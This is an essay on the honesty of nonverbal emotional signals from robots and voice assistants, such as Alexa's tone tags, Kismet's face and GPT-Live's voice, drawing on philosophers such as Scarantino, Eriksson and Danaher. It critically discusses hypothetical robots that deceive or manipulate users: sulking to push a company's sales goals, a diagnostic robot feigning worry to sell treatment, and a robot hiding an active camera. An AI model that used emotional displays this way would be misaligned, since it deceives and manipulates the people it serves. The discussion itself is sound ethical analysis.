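# Honesty in the emotional signals of robots and voice assistants

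## What are nonverbal emotional signals, and how do machines produce them?

People show emotion without words. Their voices drop, they frown, they hesitate, or they put a hand on a friend's arm. Robots and voice assistants now produce the same kinds of signals. A machine's emotional display is any nonverbal signal it produces that people read as emotion, whether it comes through voice, face, gesture, movement or touch.

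Since November 2019, for example, developers in the United States have been able to choose an emotional tone for replies from Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Gao (2019), in *Use New Alexa Emotions and Speaking Styles*, suggested a disappointed or empathetic tone for a customer who asks for the score when their favourite team has lost. The developer puts the sentence inside a tag that names the emotion and sets its intensity to low, medium or high. Without the tag, Alexa reads the same sentence in a neutral voice.

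The sentence "Your team lost, three to one" is equally true in both versions. Many listeners will take the tone of the sorrowful version for sympathy, but it is there because a developer typed a tag. Can that tone be honest or dishonest, and what would it have to match to be honest? Most honesty standards for AI give little help with this because they were written with sentences in mind.

### The channels

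Urakami and Seaborn (2022), in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*, grouped the signals a robot can produce by the human sense that detects them. They treat anything in an exchange that a person assigns meaning to as a nonverbal cue, even if no one meant to send it.

Voice probably reaches the most people. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Much of the emotion in speech comes from prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and timing. Alexa's disappointed tone, for example, is a change in prosody. Sounds that are not words can also convey emotion. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, lets customers write sighs, gulps, gasps and stammers into a script.

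Designers have mostly modelled robot faces on the human face. The robot Flobi has red lights in its cheeks that simulate a blush. People also draw conclusions quickly from a robot's gaze. When one robot kept eye contact with a single member of a group, people thought it favoured that person. Robots can use gestures too, and Urakami and Seaborn describe one that plays catch and throws up its arms or shrugs at a near miss. The small toy robot Cozmo uses posture, lowering its head to show that it is inactive.

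The speed and smoothness of a movement also carry meaning. One research robot draws its hand back slightly when it and a person reach for the same object, as a polite person would. Some movements look emotional even though nobody designed them to. *Communicative Robot Signals* (Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) discusses a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, that turns in a circle to reset its navigation software. Onlookers thought it was confused or being extra careful.

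Touch is the least familiar channel. A haptic cue is a signal that a person feels through the skin, such as a stroke, a hug or warmth. Yoshida and Yonezawa built a stuffed bear that uses breathing, a heartbeat and changes in temperature to suggest a bodily and mental state.

### Scripted expressions: Kismet

How a machine produces an emotional display determines whether the display has to correspond to anything inside the machine. It does have to in Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the 1990s. Kismet is about one and a half times the size of an adult's head and has movable eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. In *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, Breazeal (2003) describes the whole process from sensor input to facial expression.

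It starts with three "drives", for company, toys and rest. Each is a number that drifts out of its comfortable range when the robot gets too little of what it needs. The drives for company and toys can also go out of range when it gets too much. Software combines these numbers with camera and microphone data to detect conditions such as "threatening toy" or "long absence of a wanted toy".

Each condition has three values between −1250 and 1250. Arousal measures how stimulating the condition is, valence measures how pleasant it is, and stance measures how far the robot should approach or withdraw. For example, a threatening toy has an arousal of 1200 and a valence and stance of −1000 each. Breazeal's team chose these values by hand.

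The emotions then compete. Each has an activation level:

activation = E + B + P − δ

E measures how well the current arousal, valence and stance fit the emotion. B is a fixed offset that makes some emotions easier to trigger than others. P helps an active emotion persist so that the robot does not switch rapidly between states, and δ makes the emotion fade within seconds. The robot selects the emotion with the highest activation and sends that emotion's three values to the motors.

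The face is a blend of nine stored postures. For arousal, the blend is αH + (1 − α)L, where H is the high-arousal face (surprise), L is the low-arousal face (fatigue), and α runs from 0 to 1. When α is 0.8, the features are four-fifths of the way from tired to surprised, before valence and stance contribute. Three extra postures provide expressions the blend cannot produce, such as the snarl of anger.

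A fearful face on Kismet corresponds to a set of numbers that also influence what the robot does next. Breazeal set a lower threshold for expressions than for actions, so if someone shakes a toy close to Kismet's face, the robot looks fearful before it shuts its eyes and turns away. A person who reads the expression correctly can predict the movement.

The display is also meant to influence the person watching. Kismet looks sorrowful when it has gone a long time without a toy, and Breazeal writes that the expression is "intended to elicit attentive acts from the human". She put quotation marks around "emotion" where she meant an analogy with animals or people, but someone looking at the robot's face doesn't see that qualification.

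Holthaus and colleagues apply a similar test to Cozmo, which signals disappointment when nobody gives it a fist bump in time. They classify the signal as honest because the robot's software models a desire for the fist bump. Yet they also write that a robot that displays emotion is dishonestly implying that it can feel. That second judgment requires an actual feeling behind the display, not just a variable in the software, and which standard should apply is still disputed.

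### Speech with a style setting

Text-to-speech software takes in a written sentence and produces audio of a voice reading it. In a system with a style setting, the developer also supplies a label, and a neural network changes the sound to match it. The system does not need an internal state that corresponds to the label. For example, Gao's sample for "disappointed" at high intensity is a complaint from Marvin, the depressed robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and Alexa can deliver it without being gloomy.

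The label may still depend on something outside the machine. A sports app can check the score and add the sorrowful tag only after a defeat. Unlike a randomly chosen tone, the sorrowful tone then indicates a real event that is bad for the listener, but it gives no information about Alexa's own state.

Amazon had a commercial reason to add the tones. Gao reported that, in early customer feedback, satisfaction with the voice experience was 30% higher when Alexa responded with emotion. Amazon's *Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML) Reference* lists the emotion tag among those developers can use. Newer products offer far more than two emotions. ElevenLabs has tags for "sorrowful", "flatly", "deadpan" and "resigned tone", among many others, and customers can combine them so that a voice hesitates and then turns regretful. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, Meshram and Gubin (2026) announced audio tags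 for Google's speech model in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* page, which covers the later Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, describes a way for developers to keep the dialogue separate from the "acting notes". These systems generally work this way, with people writing both the words and the directions for delivering them, and the software producing the speech.

### Models that produce speech directly

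ChatGPT's first voice mode chained three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. Uberti and Malkani (2026) note in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that this arrangement lost cues such as tone and pacing because the models passed only text to one another. The second generation used a single model that took in and produced audio, but it still had to wait for the user to finish speaking. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, processes incoming sound and generates speech at the same time. It decides many times a second whether to speak, pause, interrupt or stay quiet.

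In such a model, nobody has to tag the sentence. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes a related model, GPT-Realtime-2, whose tone can be calm while it resolves an issue, empathetic when the user is frustrated and upbeat when it confirms a success. Developers can also set an agent's general tone, pace and style through the system prompt, the standing instructions they give a model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

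To sound empathetic, the model has to pick up signs of frustration in the user, or at least something that goes along with frustration, so its tone reflects the conversation. The design doesn't require a matching state in the model, though one might exist. A large model could form a functional emotion in training, meaning an internal representation that shapes its behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the model feels anything. A developer can write "sound warm" in a system prompt without knowing whether the model has such a state.

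In GPT-Live, the model that talks is often not the one that works out the answer, because it passes hard questions to a separate reasoning model and keeps the conversation going in the meantime. Uberti and Malkani describe this as decoupling "talking" from deeper "thinking". The voice model therefore sets the tone, whether confident or worried, and the reasoning model's doubts can affect that tone only if the result it returns includes them.

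GPT-Live produces "mhmm" while the user is speaking so that, in OpenAI's words, "you know it's following along". This is accurate in a limited sense, because the voice model is processing the user's speech at that moment, but the reasoning model may not have received any of it yet. Uberti and Malkani say that when the system turns the conversation into separate messages, a brief acknowledgement like this should not necessarily become its own message, so someone checking the transcript for honesty could miss it.

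### Generated movement

Reachy Mini, a desktop robot from Pollen Robotics and Hugging Face, has a movable head, a rotating base and two antennae, but no facial expressions. Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, made it act out ten emotions with an expression generator from Pollen Robotics. They took a valence and an arousal value for each emotion from established psychological models. They then used Laban Movement Analysis, a system from dance for describing movement, to choose motions that fit those values. The robot also made nonverbal sounds.

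Valence and arousal also controlled Kismet's face, but those values came from its drives and sensors. The researchers took Reachy Mini's values from a list of emotions they wanted to test, so its expressions did not depend on what was happening in or around the robot.

In their study, a hundred participants watched a ten-second clip of each emotion and chose from a wheel of twenty emotions. They picked the intended emotion 30.5% of the time, compared with about 5% for random guessing. They identified anger 81.8% of the time, love 1% of the time, and disgust never. They were better at telling whether an expression was broadly positive or negative, and intense or mild. A robot can send an emotional message that its designer did not intend, even when the designer has worked hard on it. However, watching online clips without context makes the task harder than it would be at home.

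A language model can choose or design a robot's gestures in place of researchers. The software gives the model the conversation so far, along with a list of the robot's gestures or a description of its joints. The model returns the name of a gesture, or code that moves the joints, and the motors carry it out. If the user mentions a funeral, the model may choose a bowed head because that suits the text. As with directly generated speech, the gesture only has to fit the conversation by the model's estimate, and the system doesn't need a variable for sadness. A designer could add one, as Breazeal did, and have the language model use it to choose gestures.

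### Why people respond to machines as if they were social

People respond to these displays even though they know a machine made them. Researchers call this finding "computers are social actors". According to Breazeal's summary of the studies that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass published in 1996, people generally treat computers as they might treat other people. This is true even of computer experts and critics of computers, so ignorance about machines is a poor explanation.

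People seem to read social cues automatically, before they have considered what is sending them. Rogel and colleagues cite an experiment by Erel and others that used an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort items into paired categories. Participants were slower when the direction of an abstract robot's movement clashed with its usual social meaning. Ignoring that meaning would have helped them, but apparently they could not. Rogel and colleagues also cite a study in which people interpreted the motion of an automatic door as a social gesture.

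Reaction times are weak evidence of belief, because people can react to the door without thinking that it wants anything. Anthropomorphism, attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human, can be a considered opinion or a passing reaction, and a person may have the reaction without holding the opinion. A football fan may hear sympathy in Alexa's voice, feel slightly better, and still answer "no" when a friend asks whether Alexa was sorry.

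### Trust, compliance and appropriate reliance

A display may change a person's trust in a system, compliance with it, or appropriate reliance on it. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system, and researchers measure it by questionnaire or by behaviour. Compliance is doing what the system asks or advises, with or without trust. Appropriate reliance means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so researchers can measure it only if the system gives both right and wrong advice.

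A man might have a home robot that reminds him to take his blood pressure tablet. He thinks the robot mixes up his tablets, and he would give it a low score for trust on a questionnaire. One evening it repeats the reminder in a worried voice. Refusing feels unkind, so he takes the tablet, which is compliance without trust. He had already taken that day's tablet at breakfast, so the advice was wrong and his reliance on it was inappropriate. The next evening the reminder is correct, but he is annoyed about the day before and ignores it. His behaviour now matches his low trust, but his reliance is inappropriate again because he has ignored correct advice.

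An experiment that measured only compliance would count the first evening as a success for the worried voice, while one that used only a trust questionnaire might find no effect. The difference between compliance and trust matters more with expressive machines, because one polished feature encourages people to make assumptions about the rest of the robot. Holthaus and colleagues point out that a sophisticated voice may lead people to think a robot's perception is equally advanced when it is not.

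## Can a tone of voice or a gesture say something false?

On the usual definition, a person lies by asserting something they believe is false. A sigh doesn't assert anything, so nobody can contradict it, and a machine could apparently sigh without lying.

In *Straight talk*, the philosopher John Eriksson (2009) accepts part of this, writing that a smile is neither true nor false and so cannot be a lie. The same goes for the word "Hurrah", which expresses delight but reports no fact. Yet both can be insincere. Eriksson explains that a sentence such as "It is raining" both reports the weather and expresses the speaker's belief about it. The sentence is true if it is raining, and the speaker is sincere if they believe that it is. A smile seems to express a feeling without reporting anything.

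### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Some gestures can be lies. A man who nods when his wife asks whether he locked the back door is lying if he knows he didn't, because by convention a nod means "yes". A robot that nods in answer to the same question gives a false answer if it didn't lock the door, even if it has no beliefs and so can't strictly lie.

A person can also mislead without asserting anything false. Eriksson retells the story of St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors rowed up and asked where Athanasius was. "Not far away", he replied, and rowed past them. People can do this with objects and gestures too. For example, a boy whose mother asks about his homework might hold up an exercise book full of last week's work.

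Deceiving is broader: it covers any way of causing or sustaining a false belief. A footballer who rolls on the grass clutching a healthy knee deceives the referee if the referee believes him. The referee infers the injury from how injured players usually behave, not from a convention that rolling on the grass means "my knee hurts". Authors differ on whether deception requires intent, which affects whether cases like the Fetch robot's unintended look of confusion count as deception.

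Most emotional displays by machines are more like the footballer's roll than the husband's nod, because they rely on people inferring a state from behaviour that usually goes with it.

### What an expression communicates besides emotion

In *How to Do Things with Emotional Expressions* (2017), the philosopher Andrea Scarantino argues that a sigh communicates much more than a feeling. If he is right, there is more to check than whether the feeling is real. His theory of affective pragmatics explains what emotional expressions mean in context, and it draws on two psychologists who disagreed sharply.

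Paul Ekman held that emotions produce facial expressions involuntarily. A happy person's smile, known as a Duchenne smile, differs in form from a polite smile, which Ekman called a false expression. Alan Fridlund objected that an animal that involuntarily showed its fear in every fight would invite attack, so evolution would have eliminated such displays. He saw facial expressions as tools for dealing with others, and a polite smile as a display of courtesy rather than a pretence of happiness. The behaviour of tenpin bowlers fits his view, since they are presumably happy as soon as the pins fall in a strike, but smile when they turn round to their friends.

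A robot's smile would be at best an imitation in Ekman's view, but calling it false would make little sense in Fridlund's, because he does not treat a smile as a claim about feeling.

Scarantino agrees with Fridlund that expressions can be voluntary, but argues that they still carry information about emotions. This is "natural information", the kind that smoke carries about fire because the two tend to occur together. Someone who utters a sentence intends the listener to recognise what he or she is trying to communicate, but a person can bare his teeth in anger without any such intention.

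Because emotions go together with other things, an expression carries information about those things as well. Scarantino sorts them using speech act theory, which J. L. Austin and John Searle developed to describe what people do with sentences, such as asserting, requesting, promising and expressing feelings. Emotional expressions make four similar "communicative moves", usually all at once. Crying is Scarantino's example of sadness:

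| Move | What crying conveys, in the right context | What should match |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive: manifests an emotion | The person is sad | Nothing in the outside world |
| Declarative: represents a state of affairs | The person has suffered a loss | The expression should fit the world |
| Imperative: directs someone else's behaviour | Others should give help and support | The other person should make the world fit |
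| Commissive: commits the expresser to a course of action | The person will disengage from the world | The expresser should make the world fit |

### A robot slumps

Suppose a companion robot asks a woman to play a word game and she says she is busy. Its head drops, its shoulders roll forward and it gives a low, falling whine.

The slump manifests sadness, so it is insincere if the robot isn't sad. Whether a robot could be sad depends on what an emotion is, and Scarantino's account doesn't rule it out. None of the three leading scientific theories that Scarantino discusses strictly requires an emotion to involve feelings. An emotion could be a motivational state that takes priority over other plans. A robot whose internal variables worked like that would at least be a candidate for having emotions, unlike one that plays a stored animation whenever it detects the word "no".

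The slump also represents a loss, which is false if the robot lost nothing through the refusal. In a robot built like Kismet, the refusal might push the drive for company out of range, which is a loss in a very thin sense. If the game was memory training that the woman's doctor had recommended, she was the one who really lost something, but she would probably take the slump to be about the robot's loss.

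Read as an imperative, the slump is a demand that she comfort the robot or change her mind. A demand, like "Pass the salt", can't be false. It is insincere if nobody wants it met, but the company that sells the robot may well want her to play. She is then wrong about whose demand it is, because she thinks she is meeting the robot's need when she is helping the company reach a sales target.

Finally, a sad person tends to withdraw, so by slumping, the robot commits itself to leaving the user alone for a while. If it asks again in a bright voice ten seconds later, the commitment was empty. Anyone with a log of the robot's behaviour can check whether it left the user alone.

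Scarantino gives all four moves the same sincerity condition, which is that the person has the emotion. An angry frown both represents an insult and threatens an attack, and it is sincere in both respects if the person is angry. By this test, the robot's slump is insincere in every respect if the robot is not sad. The slump can still be partly accurate. If the robot slumps only when it is about to stop asking, the woman can rely on the slump to predict that it will stop, just as people can rely on Kismet's fearful face to predict that it will turn away.

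People can assert, request or promise almost anything in words, but an emotional expression can convey only a few things. This limits what a slumped posture can misrepresent. As Scarantino points out, a person can't use an angry face to represent that two plus two is four, or to ask someone to come back tomorrow at three.

### Objections to the theory

In *What the Theory of Affective Pragmatics Does and Doesn't Do* (2017), the psychologists Agneta Fischer and Disa Sauter doubted that every expression makes all four moves. Someone who grimaces at a disgusting film while alone, for example, doesn't seem to be communicating with anyone. They also thought the moves overlap. Anyone who infers that a man is angry has already inferred that he blames somebody and may attack, so the extra categories may add little. And they found expressions only loosely linked to future action, because a man with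 clenched fists may hit someone, curse, slam a door or sit still.

In *Twelve Questions for the Theory of Affective Pragmatics*, Scarantino (2017) conceded that some expressions probably never evolved as signals, but replied that onlookers can still learn from them. His account explains the overlap, since information about blame and attack is "nested" inside the information that someone is angry. He also argued that an angry person who clenches his fists commits to a broad goal, which he can pursue in several ways and be more or less committed to.

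The overlap objection is fair for people but much weaker for robots. In a person, sadness, loss and withdrawal usually occur together, so an observer who detects one can guess the others. An engineer can make a robot slump without any of them, or with withdrawal but no sadness. The four moves therefore have to be checked separately in a machine, even if psychologists could manage without the list.

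Fischer and Sauter also stressed context. People cry from grief, from relief, when their football team wins and at their child's first performance. Scarantino agrees, and assigns meaning to the expression and its context together. Cozmo's lowered head, which signals inactivity, would probably look like hurt if it came just after someone refused to play. A test of honesty that examined only the movement would miss this difference.

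Another commentator, Julia Fischer, pointed out that a promise creates an obligation, unlike an angry face. Scarantino answered that a person who shows guilt over cheating on a partner arguably does take on an obligation, but admitted that this didn't fully answer the objection. If Fischer is right, a robot that slumps and then pesters its owner has wrongly signaled what it would do next, but it hasn't broken a promise.

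### What sincerity requires

People who disagree about whether Alexa's sorrowful tone is sincere may be using different ideas of sincerity. Eriksson distinguishes four such ideas about speech, some of which also apply to emotional displays.

The standard view among philosophers is that people are sincere if they have the state of mind that their words express. Eriksson calls this "sincerity as showing" and tests it with two examples. Michael wrongly believes that he likes cherries, and says "Cherries, yummy". Sara likes vanilla ice cream but believes that she dislikes it. She says "Vanilla ice-cream, yummy" to get past the guards at a factory she wants to shut down. On the standard view, Michael is insincere and Sara is sincere, which seems the wrong way round to many people.

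A second conception puts this right by asking whether speakers present themselves as they take themselves to be. Michael does and Sara doesn't. A third, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, treats sincerity as spontaneity, a lack of inhibition. Eriksson's own addition, "sincerity as a communicative virtue", has four conditions. The speaker must:

- believe that she is in the state she takes her words to express
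- want her listener to believe this because of what she says
- not want the listener to conclude that she is in some state she thinks she isn't in
- have good grounds for expressing the state.

Athanasius fails the third condition, since he wanted his pursuers to think that he didn't know where Athanasius was. A husband who has been unfaithful many times and promises again to stop fails the fourth, even if he means it.

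Only sincerity as showing applies to a machine without much adjustment, because an engineer can look for a state that corresponds to the display. The robot Kismet has no view of itself to present. Spontaneity is also a poor guide to a machine's sincerity. We can learn something about a person from an unguarded reaction because people have to make an effort to hide their feelings, but a voice model's unscripted warmth may only be the result of training that rewarded sounding warm.

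Honesty as a communicative virtue requires wants and grounds, which developers have even if their machines don't. A developer who makes an assistant sound warm so that customers will believe it cares about them, without knowing whether it does, fails this requirement because they lack grounds for that belief.

Some displays don't invite this kind of scrutiny. Eriksson discusses a history student who recites the lecturer's account of the American Civil War in an oral exam without believing it. Both know that the exam tests what the student has learned, so it would be strange to accuse the student of insincerity. (Anthropic similarly distinguishes between sincere and performative assertions in its rules for its Claude models.) Eriksson also thinks it plausible that "Thanks" expresses gratitude by convention, whether or not the speaker feels any.

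Customers take a shop greeter's smile to mean that they are welcome and that someone will help them, not that the greeter is delighted to see every customer. The smile conveys little about the greeter's feelings, but it would be misleading if the staff then ignored them. The same convention can apply to a reception robot that smiles at everyone and a voice assistant that says a cheerful "hello".

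The slump has no such convention. People don't expect an appliance to look sad when it says no, so they are more likely to take the slump as a reaction to what they just did. The setting can also weaken a convention. If a companion robot smiles every evening at a man who lives alone, he may come to read the smile as affection, even though the reception robot gives strangers the same smile.

### Honest signals and free ones

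Biologists call a signal "honest" if it reliably goes with the thing it indicates, whether or not the animal intends anything. It is puzzling that such signals last, because an animal could often gain by faking them.

Part of the answer is that signals have to benefit both senders and receivers, a point Scarantino takes from the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins. Senders signal because the responses are useful to them, and receivers respond because they gain information. If the information becomes worthless, receivers should stop responding, and the signal should disappear.

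Cost can keep the information good. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that some signals are reliable because they are a handicap. A peacock in poor condition struggles to grow and carry a magnificent tail, so the tail is evidence of good condition. In a simple version of the idea, a signal stays honest when

cost to an honest sender < benefit of being believed < cost to a faker

Signalling then benefits honest senders and harms fakers. The harm can also come later, as punishment. Scarantino, drawing on the economist Robert Frank, notes that a man who shows anger in a public confrontation and backs down when challenged damages his reputation. Emotions have another kind of drawback, which is that they take away some of a person's control. Someone in a rage finds it harder to choose a peaceful option, which makes the threat more believable.

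This helps explain why people give expressions so much weight. In *Emotional Expressions as Speech Act Analogs*, Scarantino (2018) argues that showing anger often has more force than saying "You slighted me", partly because expressions are harder to fake than sentences. If someone shouts "I am not angry!" with a clenched jaw, most people will think they are angry.

For a machine, this difference in difficulty largely disappears. A developer can use Alexa's "disappointed" tag just as easily whether or not anything disappointing has happened. Designing a convincing display can still be hard, as it was for the researchers who tried to make Reachy Mini look disgusted. But once a display works, a company can repeat it a million times at almost no cost. Faking the signal is then about as easy as sending it honestly, so faking is worthwhile if being believed has any value.

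A display that appears regardless of the facts carries no information about them. In Scarantino's account, a sigh carries information about relief only if

p(relief | sigh and background knowledge) > p(relief | background knowledge)

This means that hearing the sigh must make relief more likely, given what the listener already knows. The same test works for the robot that slumps. Suppose it drops the subject after 20% of refusals, and slumps in 60% of those cases but only 10% of the others. A slump then raises the chance that it will drop the subject from 20% to 60%. If it slumps after every refusal, the chance stays at 20%, and the woman learns nothing from the slump about whether it will drop the subject.

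A person may respond to a robot's slump even if it carries no information, because she learned what slumps mean from people, whose slumps do. Experiments on social cues suggest that she may react before she has considered what is in front of her. Receivers should eventually stop responding to a worthless signal, but people can't easily ignore sad postures in robots while still noticing them in friends.

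This is also a problem for the theory. If a display means sadness only when it makes sadness more likely, then a robot that slumps all the time isn't expressing sadness, at least to people who know how it works. The more indiscriminate the display, the less it means and the less there is to call false. But the woman still ends up with a false belief, so the theory must be incomplete.

In *Meaning and Emotion* (2021), Constant Bonard argues that an account of meaning based on probability suits signs such as blushing but runs into difficulties with expressions that communicate. He proposes that these get their meaning from their evolutionary function. A signal whose function is to indicate danger can then mean danger even when there is none. A robot's slump didn't evolve, but a designer copied it from humans because people read it as sadness. If that is enough to give the slump a function,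 it can misrepresent even if no robot has ever been sad.

Bonard also introduces "allower-meaning", which is what people allow their signs to mean without intending it. The concept fits developers well. If the makers of the Fetch robot learned that onlookers took its turning for confusion and didn't change the movement, they would be allowing it to mean that the robot was confused.

A company can also make the robot's signals require a sacrifice again. It could program the robot to stop making requests for the rest of the day whenever it slumps. The company would then lose some of the use it wants, and the woman would learn from each slump that no more requests were coming that day. Bad reviews or fines for false displays would work as punishment does among people, provided that someone could detect the fakes.

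### Which parts of a standard for sentences carry over

The rule against asserting what one believes to be false covers gestures that stand in for words, such as nodding or shaking the head, but it hardly applies to emotional displays. A company could therefore follow the rule and still sell a robot designed to boost the company's sales by sulking.

A rule against creating false impressions also works well for tones and gestures, because it doesn't depend on sentences. The boy with the exercise book and the footballer would both break it, and so would the sulking robot if its owner came to believe that she had hurt it. The rule has to take account of the audience, however, because the slump is more likely to mislead a visiting grandchild than the engineer who built the robot and knows what triggers it.

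Some of what an emotional display conveys can be held to a standard of accuracy. When a robot slumps, an evaluator can check whether something bad happened beforehand and whether the robot withdrew afterwards. The intensity of a display can also be poorly calibrated, just as a speaker can sound more or less sure than he or she has reason to be. For example, Alexa's high-intensity disappointment is too strong a response to a missed bus.

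Sincerity is harder to extend from sentences to emotional displays. A sentence is sincere if the speaker believes it, so the corresponding test for a display is whether the machine has the emotion it shows. If it doesn't, the display may be what the philosopher John Danaher calls superficial state deception. People can't agree on how to apply this test until they agree on what would count as having the emotion.

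Gestures have no equivalent of the qualifications a writer can use, such as "probably", "so to speak", or the quotation marks Breazeal put around "emotion". A robot has no posture that means "sad, in a manner of speaking", so any qualification has to come in words, which the listener then has to weigh against the slumped posture.

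## Is it deceptive to show a feeling that is not there?

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, thinks that a robot that cries, laughs or acts worried about its owner tricks the owner into believing that the relationship is mutual. *Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020) quotes her as writing that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love".

Turkle is right only if the robot lacks the feeling and showing it anyway counts as deception. Philosophers have argued mostly about what counts as deception. More recently, researchers who study the inner workings of language models have found evidence about what may underlie a display of feeling.

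### What a robot can deceive people about

Danaher defines robotic deception as occurring when a robot uses a signal that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves an ulterior end. The end may be the manufacturer's, so the robot needs no motives of its own. He sorts cases by what the signal is about.

In external state deception, the robot misleads people about the world. Danaher imagines a diagnostic robot that gives patients a false impression of their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment. The robot could do this without saying anything false, for example by sounding worried about a harmless mole. Danaher thinks the same rules should apply to the robot as to a human who does this.

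In superficial state deception, a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. Turkle thinks a weeping robot does this. In hidden state deception, a robot conceals a capacity or inner state that it has. Danaher's example is a robot that looks away from its user while a concealed camera keeps recording. The example comes from *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), an essay on privacy and home robots.

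### Danaher's defence of simulated feeling

Danaher argues that superficial state deception usually isn't deception at all. He calls the theory behind this "ethical behaviourism", and the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly. Danaher knows that he longs for his partner because he feels it, but she has only his behaviour to go on.
2. No other evidence outweighs behaviour that is consistent and complete.
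3. So if a robot behaves consistently and completely as if it has a feeling, people should treat the feeling as genuine for ethical purposes.
4. A signal deceives only if it violates the expectations that go with it.
5. A display of feeling is therefore not deceptive merely because it comes from a robot. It is deceptive if it clashes with the robot's other behaviour.

Danaher defends the second premise against people who would look at biology or brains instead. Some people with hydrocephalus have much less brain tissue than usual but behave like anyone else, and nobody doubts that they have feelings. Danaher thinks that if one of them turned out to have no brain tissue at all, we would still have no good reason to dismiss what they seemed to feel.

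But we can also learn how a robot works, because somebody built it. If a woman learns that her whimpering robot plays a recording whenever something bumps it, she has good reason to stop feeling sorry for it. Danaher could reply that the robot's behaviour would eventually give her the same reason. An injured dog guards its paw and avoids the place where it got hurt, and this robot does neither.

That reply is less convincing for a system that learned from human examples how a suffering person behaves. A limp is no longer good evidence of a sore leg once we learn that the man is rehearsing a play. Similarly, the system might pass every test of consistency because its training rewarded it for behaving like someone who suffers.

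The argument also overlooks that people can have good reason to believe something false. A shopkeeper who checks a banknote carefully and accepts a superb forgery has acted reasonably, but the forger has still deceived him. Danaher says that his theory is about evidence, not about what feelings ultimately are. Under his theory, a robot could therefore behave exactly as if it had feelings and still have none, and its owner's reasonable belief that it had them would be false.

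Danaher can answer that critics who call the display false claim to know what is inside the robot, when they too must judge mainly by its behaviour. This is a fair answer to Turkle's "never", but it doesn't excuse a developer who adds a sad animation knowing that nothing else in the robot corresponds to it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it covers fewer displays than it might seem to. Danaher accepts that painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see, and that people should check whether its gaze follows them and whether it can describe their clothes. He considers a robot unsophisticated, not deceptive, if it shows affection but doesn't do everything a friend would. But a robot that shows affection and then acts against its user's interests may be a "false friend". By that test, a companion robot that slumps when its owner refuses a game and pesters her ten seconds later would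 probably count as a false friend.

### Deception without a deceiver

The robot ethicists Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey count it as deception if a robot's appearance and behaviour lead someone to believe that it cares about them, whatever its makers intended. Animals also deceive without planning to. The viceroy butterfly, for example, has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible. Similarly, some people with dementia mistake a toy doll for a real baby and give up their bed for it, although the manufacturer made it for children.

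Other philosophers define deception more narrowly. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper argue that Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people, doesn't deceive them, because it can do its job without anyone intending them to think it is a real seal. The Sharkeys reply that Paro can still create the illusion of a mind. A patient may know that it isn't a real seal and still believe that it is fond of her.

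The Sharkeys judge deception by its effects and accept that robot pets can improve people's wellbeing, so they don't conclude that using Paro is wrong. But they warn that people who believe a robot cares about them may confide in it, buy what it recommends or neglect their friends, and that their families may visit less. They also warn that people may overestimate what an expressive robot understands. A nursery might leave one in charge of children even though it can't tell whether a child is using scissors for a craft project or poking them into a toaster.

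Some of this is speculative, as the Sharkeys acknowledge. Their evidence about young children comes from deprived orphans and from infant monkeys raised with wire or cloth "mothers". It shows the damage a lack of care can do, but we can infer little from it about a child who has loving parents and a talking toy.

If deception needs no intent, it is harder to decide who is responsible for it. The Sharkeys hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful false beliefs that they should have foreseen. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) distinguishes users' own anthropomorphism from "anthropomimesis", the human-like features that developers build into a robot. A man who apologises to his robot vacuum cleaner after tripping over it is anthropomorphising, but if the company designed it to whimper as if hurt, the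 company shares the responsibility.

A purely harm-based view struggles to explain what is wrong with pleasant falsehoods. It seems to permit a robot to feign love for a lonely man if this makes him happy and does him no harm. The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow object that people have a duty to see the world as it is, so even a happy delusion is a minor moral failure. That judgment is harsh on someone with dementia. It seems better to ask whether the man would mind. If he would feel humiliated to learn that the affection was an act, the company behind the robot has arguably wronged him even if he never finds out.

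### Are the emotions unreal, and is the robot pretending?

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh says the accusation of deception rests on three doubtful assumptions: that the robot intends to deceive, that its emotions are unreal, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it isn't.

He dismisses the first because current robots have no intentions and most designers just want people to accept their robots. He adds that even deliberate illusions can be harmless, since nobody objects to showing young children films about talking rabbits. But unlike a rabbit in a film, a robot can stay in a child's bedroom and respond to what she tells it, and her parents may not know when that will end.

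Coeckelbergh considers two meanings of "real" in the second assumption. A real emotion might be one that comes from a living body, but people happily respond to artificial characters in films and games. Or it might be one that expresses a true inner self. He points out that the idea of such a self is fairly recent in the West and absent from some Eastern traditions, so people may not have one either.

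People usually call sympathy fake when the person expressing it lacks the concern that would make them help. If a colleague says "I'm so sorry" while hoping to get your job, you can call his sympathy fake even though he is a living human being, and you don't need a theory of his true self to do so.

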